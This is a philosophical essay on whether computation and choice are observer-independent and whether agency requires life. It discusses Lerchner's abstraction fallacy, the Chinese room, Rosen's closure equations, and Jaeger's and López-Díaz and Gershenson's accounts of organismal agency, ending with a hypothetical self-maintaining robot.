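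The account relies on functions, and a chip may have its function only because engineers designed it for a purpose. But what the engineers did is a fact about the chip's history that reinterpreting the chip can't change. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo argues that an account based on functions is more convincing than the view that computation depends on someone's perspective.

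Bishop and Nasuto give an example that seems to support the opposite view. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is 5 volts only if both inputs are. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". But if 0 volts means "true", the output is true when either input is, so the same gate computes "or".

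This shows that the physics of the gate doesn't settle which logical function it computes. But our choice of labels doesn't affect what the gate does. If we swapped the meanings of the two voltages throughout a chess computer, our description of every gate would change, but the computer would make the same moves, and changing the voltage in the same memory cell would still make it take the rook. If choosing depends on causal relations like this one, it doesn't depend on which voltage we call "true".

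Some philosophers deny that brains literally compute. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a defence of the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accepts that scientists can use computational models to study the brain but finds it problematic to say that neural systems perform computations. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, answers the charge that claims that physical systems compute confuse the map with the territory. A model is true of something if that thing has the properties the model attributes to it, though we have to be careful about which of the model's features do this. The colours on a map, for example, may show height or just make the map easier to read. A general doubt about whether physical things compute applies to brains and chips alike, so it can't show that only brains choose.

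### The abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, renewed the attack on computation as a physical fact. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, although PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he says his findings do not reflect his employer's views. His argument goes as follows:

1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. To describe a machine as computing, someone must sort them into a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1.
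2. Lerchner calls whoever does this a mapmaker. A mapmaker needs concepts to attach to the symbols, and he thinks that concepts come only from experience.
3. Computation therefore presupposes a conscious being.
4. So computation cannot be what produces consciousness in the first place.

In his view, treating a computer's description as if it were the physical process is the abstraction fallacy. He allows that some future machine might be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup, not its program.

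Lerchner's main illustration is a device that goes through a sequence of steady voltages. Depending on the key we use to interpret it, we can read the sequence as a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock market prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one key more correct than the others.

This is a good argument against saying that the device contains a melody, but the device, like Putnam's rock, goes through only one sequence. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that a real computing mechanism has many possible sequences, and that its causal organisation determines which sequence follows a given change. People choose the label "1", but the label doesn't make the transistor switch. They say that a computational property belongs to the system itself only if it survives relabelling and shows up when someone intervenes on the system.

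Lerchner agrees that a transistor really does settle into stable states. In his view, the mapmaker's only contribution is to treat those states as symbols. But then that contribution doesn't affect which move the chess program chooses. If every human vanished while two chess computers were playing each other, the computers could finish the game with no one left to interpret their voltages as ones and zeros.

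He also argues that the meaning of a symbol never causes anything. A logic gate switches, he says, because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. This is close to Kim's exclusion argument, and the same answer applies. The voltage is sufficient to make the gate switch, but the queen's value still makes a difference to the move.

### The extension to mechanisms

Lerchner discusses the mechanistic account briefly, and Bishop and Nasuto try to show at length that it commits the same fallacy. They argue that if two different machines carry out the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either machine. It must be a type that both belong to, and types are abstract. Piccinini's requirements narrow the type, but someone still has to decide which physical systems belong to it.

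They make the same reply to Ryota Kanai, whose slogan is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that a particular machine's causal organisation is a physical fact, but say that "the right organisation" is an abstract type that a mapmaker must pick out.

This argument proves too much, because it would apply to any type. Roundness is also a type, shared by oranges and planets, but an orange is round without a mapmaker. People choose which types to talk about, but that choice doesn't determine which things belong to a type. Bishop and Nasuto's own view is that consciousness depends on metabolism, which is a type shared by bacteria and whales. If belonging to a type depended on an observer, their proposal would fail too.

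They are more persuasive about agency, pointing out that Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, another defender of the mechanistic account, both accept that a system can compute without being an agent. A pocket calculator computes, but it doesn't select anything because of what would result. We can use the mechanistic account to conclude that a computer runs a particular program as a matter of fact, but not to identify which programs make choices.

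### The Chinese room

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle supposes that a computer does run its program but denies that this is enough for understanding. He imagines himself in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

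Chalmers replies that the room contains two systems. One is Searle's brain, and the other is the marks on paper, which change one another according to the rules. Searle's inability to understand Chinese therefore doesn't show that the second system can't understand it. This is right, but it gives us no positive reason to think that the second system does understand.

The reply is stronger if we apply it to choosing. Suppose a clerk who has never heard of chess works through a chess program by hand for an hourly wage. (Turing did this with his own program in 1952, in a game against a colleague.) She calculates that one move scores −4 and another 0, so she writes down the second. Changing the queen's value in her instructions from 9 to 1 would make her write down the first instead, but doubling her wages would not change the move.

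The clerk chooses to follow the instructions and moves the pencil, but the values on the paper, rather than her reasons, explain why the rook survives. So the larger system of clerk, paper and rules compares the chess moves, rather than the clerk alone. We can establish this without deciding whether that system understands anything.

Searle would object that this larger system doesn't know what a queen is. If agency means selecting actions for what they would bring about, something in the system must stand for those results. Some of Searle's early critics suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. He answered that the camera would only send in more symbols. Lerchner, by contrast, agrees that sensors and moving parts let a system's symbols refer to things in the world, and denies only that they produce experience. Reference may be enough for minimal agency, even without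 experience.

Bishop and Nasuto give an example in which what a program refers to seems to depend on us. The same program could play chess against a person or control an artist's strip of coloured lamps, with one lamp for each square of the board. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it.

But some facts about it stay the same. It selects the output with the best score, and the wiring, not anyone's opinion, determines whether that output moves a queen or changes a lamp. Moving a carved piece of wood counts as a chess move only because people have agreed on the rules of chess, but that applies to a human player's moves as well.

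### A simulated storm and a real move

Searle also said that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". Lerchner adds that a computer can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. If simulating a choice is like simulating a storm, a computer that copied every step in the driver's brain would still not choose anything.

But some simulations produce the real thing. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 does get 42. The simulation has everything addition requires, whereas a simulated storm lacks water. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling something a simulation doesn't by itself settle whether it is the real thing, and that a critic has to identify what the simulation lacks.

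A computer's chess move, like its addition, is real rather than simulated. Kasparov really lost his match against Deep Blue. However, this doesn't show that Deep Blue chose its moves, because a move from a look-up table can win a game too. We also have to ask whether the process that selects the move is a real choice.

Kanai and Ma distinguish three relations. One system simulates another, in the weakest sense, if an observer interprets its states as standing for the other's. It implements a computation if its states would make all the right transitions, including those that don't occur in a particular run. It realises the computation intrinsically if those states are also real divisions in the system that affect its behaviour. An animated film of the driver leaving home is a simulation only in the weakest sense, because changing her shopping list in one frame doesn't affect the next.

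A computer that copied how her brain works would be different. If someone removed the simulated need for food, the simulated driver would take the bicycle, whether or not anyone looked at the screen. So the computer would really compare the two journeys, just as it would really add the two numbers.

A serious objection to this comes from integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect in a system. Kanai and Ma report an argument by Findlay and colleagues (2024) that, according to the theory, an ordinary computer could simulate another system with full functional equivalence and still lack its experience. If choosing requires experience, the simulated driver might not choose. But if choosing requires only that a comparison of results determines the action, functional equivalence is enough, provided it includes the internal steps.

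The simulated driver would not bring home real food, and Drescher's agent doesn't eat real fruit. The things they act on are simulated, but the selection takes place in a real machine, and its result changes what happens next in that machine. If engineers connected the simulated driver's output to a real car, the same selection would send the car to a real shop.

### Are the program's reasons its own?

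Lerchner would still call this "simulated agency", because he contrasts it with the purposes of a subject that has experiences. That definition of agency requires more, and nothing in the chess program's code shows that the program meets it.

On the minimal definition, the chess program's reasons are its own in one important way, because the queen's value is in the program, not just in a description of it, and affects the move even if a programmer supplied it.

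The reasons are not the program's own in another way as well. Deep Blue gained nothing by beating Kasparov, and losing would not have harmed it. The engineers and Kasparov cared who won. A hungry rat, by contrast, will starve if it makes enough bad choices, whether or not anyone interprets its behaviour. Bishop and Nasuto think that a real agent must have something at stake in this sense, and that its metabolism gives it that stake.

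## Must an agent be a living thing?

A physicalist can believe that brains and computers differ in kind without appealing to souls, uncomputable processes or chance. The difference might be that a brain belongs to a living body, which has to keep itself going, while a computer doesn't have to do anything of the sort. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the most detailed case for this. They think that every organism is an agent, even a bacterium, and that no algorithm or machine is one. Their argument has four steps:

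1. Organisms face situations that nobody has defined for them, so they must first find out what is relevant.
2. An algorithm works within a fixed set of terms, so it never has to do this.
3. What is relevant to something depends on its goals, and those goals must be its own.
4. Goals of one's own come from having to keep oneself alive, which organisms have to do and algorithms don't.

They conclude that agency is not a kind of computation. A computer may imitate parts of it, but they think no algorithm can capture all of it. They also say that their account breaks no law of physics and does not depend mainly on randomness.

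### Finding out what matters

Jaeger and colleagues use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world. It has 64 squares, six kinds of piece and a complete set of rules for moving them, and nothing else affects the game. McCarthy's driver lives in a large world. The colour of the traffic lights matters to her. The colour of the car in front usually doesn't, but it does if she is following a friend in a red car.

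What matters also depends on who is acting. A porpoise and a paramecium (a single-celled creature that moves by beating tiny hairs) both swim. The paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices this stickiness, but its shape has to suit the way water flows around a large body.

Jaeger and colleagues call the process of picking out what matters "relevance realisation". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed a standard way to state a problem for a computer, which specifies a starting state, a goal and the available actions. Someone has to know what is relevant before they can write any of these down. Nobody can list everything that might matter, and the things that do matter share no property that a program could test for. Rules of thumb can narrow the search, but only for an agent that already recognises which rule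 suits the situation. A program that has to search for the right things to consider needs a way to limit that search too, and so on without end.

This regress is a difficulty for a program that has to decide explicitly what to consider. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower version in 1969, which AI researchers call the frame problem. But organisms would face the regress too if they had to decide everything explicitly. A bacterium avoids it because it has receptors for certain chemicals and nothing in it responds to most others. Evolution produced this mechanism, and engineers can build similar ones. A smoke detector, for example, responds to smoke without first deciding what is relevant. The first two steps therefore don't show that organisms have an ability that machines lack, and the argument depends mostly on the claim about goals.

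### How a cell keeps itself going

A living cell makes molecules, assembles them into working structures, and controls what passes through its membrane. Each of these processes depends on the others. The cell's metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which fold and fit together properly only if conditions inside the cell are right. The cell maintains those conditions by controlling what passes through its membrane, and it builds the membrane and its pumps from the proteins and fats its metabolism produces. If any of the three processes stops for long, the others fail.

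Biologists call this arrangement organisational closure. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish the matter and energy flowing through a cell from the constraints that direct the flow. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction without being used up. In a system with organisational closure, each constraint depends on at least one other for its existence and helps produce at least one other. The cell is closed only in this sense. It still needs food from outside, but it makes the enzymes that process the food.

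A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, because its heat melts the wax that it burns. But the flame didn't make the wick and can't repair it. A cell has to keep replacing the parts that keep it alive, or it dies. This dependence on its own continued activity is called precariousness. It gives the cell a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer, which Jaeger and colleagues express as "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive".

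Like McCarthy, Jaeger (2023) appeals to organisation. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, he says that living things differ from non-living ones in "organization rather than composition", since both contain the same chemical elements. But he means the organisation of a cell, whose parts keep producing one another, whereas McCarthy means the kind found in a chess program, where a comparison of results determines the move.

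### Rosen's circle

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen tried to show that this sort of organisation is beyond any computer. According to *Closing the Loop* (2024), he began work on the subject in 1958, first with graphs and then with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies mappings between things. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives his model as three equations:

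- **f(A) = B.** The metabolism, f, turns raw material A into products B.
- **Φ(B) = f.** A repair process, Φ, uses the products to renew the metabolism.
- **β(f) = Φ.** A further process, β, uses the metabolism to renew the repair process.

Something now has to renew β. Rosen avoided an endless series of repairers by letting the products B serve as β, so that B(f) = Φ. The metabolism then makes the products, the products make the repair process, and the repair process makes the metabolism. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, using Aristotle's term for what brings about a change.

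He claimed that a computer model of such a system might reproduce some of the organism's behaviour but would always leave out something the organism could do. If he was right, organisms would be counterexamples to the thesis that a computer can simulate every physical system.

Programmers routinely handle circles like this one, even though B is both a product and a process, because many programming languages allow one function to return another as its output. Suppose we write three functions so that, whatever their input, f returns B, B returns Φ, and Φ returns f. Then f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f and B(f) = Φ, so a three-line program satisfies all of Rosen's equations. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart showed this rigorously in 2009 by solving the equations in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express exactly the functions a Turing machine can compute.

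So the equations for closure don't rule out modeling it on a computer. Rosen's reasoning has other problems too. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that he was wrong to think the third equation follows from the rest of his model, and that it should count as an assumption about living things. *Integral Biomathics* reports that other critics have concluded that his central proof is wrong.

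Of course, the three-line program isn't alive. All three functions exist as soon as the program loads, and none of them has to build another. Jaeger and colleagues say much the same in reply to Mossio, Longo and Stewart. In a cell, the processes physically build one another, so none can start until the others are already running. The biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr calls this the starting problem. (Cells today avoid it by coming from other cells.)

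This is a good reason to deny that the program is a cell, but not that a program could simulate one. A simulation can begin with all its enzymes in place, just as a new cell does when its parent divides. Jaeger accepted in 2023 that certain computational models can capture the circular dynamics of closure. The later paper even agrees that Rosen's claim seems to miss the point, because "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is".

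### Possibilities that nobody can list

To formalise an organism completely, someone would have to state in advance everything that might matter to it and everything that it or its descendants might do. Jaeger and colleagues think this is impossible because an organism's goals, actions and affordances (the opportunities and obstacles that its surroundings present to that particular organism) keep changing one another. An open door, for example, gives a person the opportunity to enter a room. Once inside, the person finds new opportunities, which may lead to new goals, and those goals change which features of the room matter.

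Evolution does the same thing on a larger scale. Before flowers existed, no animal could live on nectar, and it is hard to see how anyone could have listed nectar-feeding as a possible way of life. The biologist Stuart Kauffman therefore thinks that the space of possibilities grows as life evolves.

Perhaps nobody could have written the list, but a simulation wouldn't need it. A simulation of every molecule in a bacterium and in the drop of water around it would have no entry for "food" or "danger". It would calculate how the molecules moved, and we could say afterwards that the simulated bacterium had fed or escaped. Whether such a simulation could be exact depends on whether the laws of physics are computable, which nobody knows. But Jaeger and colleagues say that their account needs no new laws, so it gives no new reason to think that the laws of physics aren't computable.

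They also compare their argument to Gödel's theorem, but the comparison is loose, because Gödel didn't show that anything else, such as a bacterium, can do what a formal system can't.

Jaeger and colleagues have a better point about explanation, but it doesn't separate organisms from machines. A record of where every molecule went would not show that the bacterium had turned because it was heading away from food, just as a record of every voltage in a chess computer would not show that it was protecting its queen.

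### Do learned systems work in fixed terms?

The second step of the argument fits older programs better than recent ones. The programmers of a traditional chess engine decide that it will count material, and they set the value of each piece. Nobody made such choices for the networks that researchers examined in 2025. The Sokoban network had learned to represent its plans, and Anthropic's language model had learned to represent possible rhymes.

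Jaeger and colleagues answer that even when a system learns without explicit instruction, someone has set up the framework in which it learns. In their view, a program that can switch between several frameworks just has one larger framework. Jaeger adds that whatever patterns a network finds were already in its data, even if no human could have seen them.

If we understand "fixed terms" this broadly, it is hard to imagine a learner without them. What a child learns also depends on the brain she was born with and on the light and sound that reach her. Her eyes can't detect radio waves, however much she learns. If her concepts can still be new, it isn't obvious why the network's can't be.

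A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish between changing the probabilities in a fixed network of variables, rearranging the connections between them, and acquiring new variables, such as a new way of sensing the world. They say a current AI system may adjust its parameters and find correlations without creating the relationship with its surroundings that would make success matter to it.

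But a single animal rarely acquires a new sense either. Evolution adds senses over many generations, so comparing one trained network with a whole lineage of organisms would be unfair. The more important limit is that the Sokoban network may find new ways to get boxes onto targets but can't change what counts as success.

### Whose goal is it?

Jaeger argues that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. A programmer or company supplies its goal, even if only indirectly through its training, so the goal is extrinsic. An organism's basic goal is intrinsic, because it comes from the organism's own activity of keeping itself alive. The obvious objection is that a rat's goals come from natural selection, so the rat didn't choose them any more than the Sokoban network chose its own.

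One difference is that programmers have purposes and natural selection doesn't, but this can be separated from the difference that Jaeger cares about. Suppose that biochemists build a bacterium from bottled chemicals to clean up spilt oil. It makes and repairs its own parts, and it starves if it can't find any oil. If closure is the source of intrinsic goals, this bacterium has them, even though its designers had a purpose for it. Now suppose that a chess program came about by chance. Nobody would have given it a goal, but it would still have nothing at stake in winning or losing.

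So on the best version of this view, a goal is a system's own because the system's survival now depends on pursuing it. A goal that came from training or design can still be the system's own. The Sokoban network doesn't have a goal of its own on this view, because nothing happens to the network if the boxes stay where they are.

But many goals that are clearly an organism's own don't help to keep it alive. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, breed and die. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring or relatives, and he treats human suicide as a curious exception. That may explain how the salmon's behaviour evolved, but it relies on the goal's history, which wasn't supposed to matter. It doesn't explain the hunger striker, who may have no children and may be acting for strangers.

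Jaeger and colleagues say that a system that can't perish, or at least suffer strain or damage, has no reason to act, though they admit in a note that nobody yet fully understands how the norm of staying alive is connected to other norms. Their claim seems too strong. If the driver found that nothing could hurt her, she would no longer need to shop for food, but she might still drive across town to see her sister. Precariousness may explain why any creatures have goals, but it doesn't follow that every goal depends on it.

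### What a bacterium does

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde defined agency by three conditions, without mentioning computation. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be the source of its own activity (asymmetry) and regulate that activity by its own norms (normativity). A bacterium meets the asymmetry condition when it swims, but not when it drifts in a current.

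López-Díaz and Gershenson group this definition with those that treat agency as robust self-stabilisation, which they think would count flames and thermostats as agents. This criticism seems unfair, because the condition about norms excludes a thermostat, whose set point matters only to the people in the room.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* meets all three conditions. It swims in a straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. Its receptors in effect compare the current concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration of sugar is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the sugar.

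Jaeger and colleagues regard this as a simple kind of anticipation. The bacterium's inherited machinery acts as a prediction that food will be where the concentration is higher, and the prediction can fail. They don't claim the bacterium intends anything. They even say the bacterium is too simple to have a wrong model of the world, which makes it hard to see in what sense it has a model at all.

An old experiment tests what the bacterium is responding to. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* that couldn't use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. The sugar did them no good, but they kept going for it, unlike the rats that stopped pressing a lever once they no longer wanted the food. This is what we would expect from a situation-action rule such as "go towards the fruit". (*E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to its own energy supply, so its needs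 do have some influence on where it swims.)

The rule exists because it kept the bacterium's ancestors alive, and the bacterium's own survival depends on whether the rule works. The bacterium is therefore an agent by the definition of Barandiaran and his colleagues. But there is no evidence that it compares the outcomes of swimming on and tumbling, so it is probably not an agent in the sense of selecting actions for what they would bring about.

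The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell connects the two kinds of agency in *Free Agents* (2023), a history of how choice evolved. The first cells had to keep themselves alive, so they had something to act for. Those that could move could act on what they sensed. Nervous systems later added more steps between sensing and acting, which allowed animals to combine signals, remember past events, and eventually imagine the results of different actions before choosing one. Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, Mitchell gives physical indeterminism an important role, because he thinks it leaves organisms room to settle what happens.

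Mitchell's account explains why a rat can do more than a bacterium and why animals compare actions at all. But the way comparison arose in living things doesn't show that it can't arise in any other way. Flight also evolved in animals that needed to stay alive, but aeroplanes can fly without having that need.

### Closure without life

Some biologists doubt that agency is a useful idea even for organisms. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticised it as a research concept in 2025. López-Díaz and Gershenson report their argument that "agency" is often just a label for behaviour biologists don't yet understand, and that no experiment could show the label was wrong. For example, once we know how the receptors of *E. coli* control its tumbling, calling the bacterium an agent doesn't seem to predict anything more.

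López-Díaz and Gershenson try to answer this criticism by separating four conditions that experimenters could test:

- **Autonomy:** the system renews the constraints that it depends on.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends to maintain or restore the conditions in which it can survive.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in advance, by means of internal processes that it also maintains.
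- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it senses, what it controls and what counts as success.

They start with a diagram of a cell that has closure, senses and responses, then remove one set of relations after another. Without the senses and responses, the system still maintains itself but can't adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, so they don't count it as a full agent. Removing more relations leaves one system that keeps traces of earlier reactions but has no closure, and another with a minimal form of closure.

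One system ranks above another only if it has all the other's relations. Neither of the last two systems has all the other's relations, so neither ranks higher. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of systems have no ranking. This improves on a single scale from thermostats to people because it allows a system to have more of one thing that matters and less of another.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also say that closure is "substrate-neutral", so a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it renewed its own constraints, had norms tied to its own survival, and anticipated what was coming. They say people can't yet build such a machine because of the limits of present engineering, not because of the material.

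Jaeger is much more pessimistic. He thinks that putting an algorithm into a robot makes no difference as long as the algorithm runs on a digital computer, because engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware. A cell has no such separation, since its genes specify the enzymes that read them. This distinguishes a cell from a laptop, but a factory could have the same loop if its program directed the manufacture of the chips that ran it. Jaeger predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biology laboratory.

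The tests that López-Díaz and Gershenson propose resemble the experiments on the Sokoban network. To test for closure, researchers would disable a part and see whether the system restored or replaced it without outside help. To test for anticipation, they would look for internal activity that helps predict how well the system will survive. They would then disrupt that activity, check that they hadn't damaged the system in general, and see whether its actions became less suited to survival.

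These tests could make claims about agency refutable by experiment, which DiFrisco and Gawne say they currently are not. So far, however, López-Díaz and Gershenson offer only untested predictions about particular systems. They expect, for example, that some recently developed polymer bubbles, which grow and reproduce without living parts, will show little sign of anticipation.

### A robot with something to lose

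The hardest case for these theories is a machine that maintains itself. The closest example López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss is a xenobot, a small cluster of living cells that researchers assemble to behave like a robot. Because its cells are already alive, we can't use it to test whether an agent must be alive.

We can instead imagine a robot that explores a desert. It charges its battery from a solar panel at its base, patches its casing, and replaces worn wheels from a store of spares. Before each trip it compares the possible results. With 100 units of charge, it visits a nearby rock, which takes 60 units there and back, rather than a more distant one that would take 130. If dust on the panel leaves it with only 50 units, it stays at the base and cleans the panel. If it misjudges a trip, its battery runs out and it never moves again.

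| | Bacterium | Chess program | Desert robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains its own boundary | yes | no | yes, with spare materials |
| Adjusts its own dealings with its surroundings | yes | only by making moves | yes |
| May cease to function if it acts badly | yes | no | yes |
| Makes the parts it depends on | yes | no | no |
| Compares the results of its actions | no evidence | yes | yes |

The bacterium maintains itself but doesn't seem to compare anything, while the chess program compares moves without maintaining itself. Neither is simply a more complex version of the other, and which of them counts as an agent depends on whether we are asking about self-maintenance or the comparison of options.

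The robot has much of both. It stops working without charge, so its charge matters to it in a way that the queen's value doesn't matter to the chess program. But a factory made its chips and wheels, so it lacks organisational closure. By Jaeger's standard it is still a tool that acts for its makers.

Suppose that engineers improve the robot until it has closure. They first give it a workshop that can make wheels from desert minerals, then one that can make solar panels and chips, and finally one that can also make its own tools. The robot would then depend on nobody. Yet it might compare the two rocks in exactly the same way before and after the last tool arrived. If picking the nearer rock wasn't a choice before, it is hard to see how a new machine tool could make it one.

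A defender of closure can reply that the robot's goals become its own only when it makes every part it depends on. But people don't do that either. Someone with a pacemaker may need a device her body can't make or repair, and nobody thinks she has fewer goals of her own after the operation.
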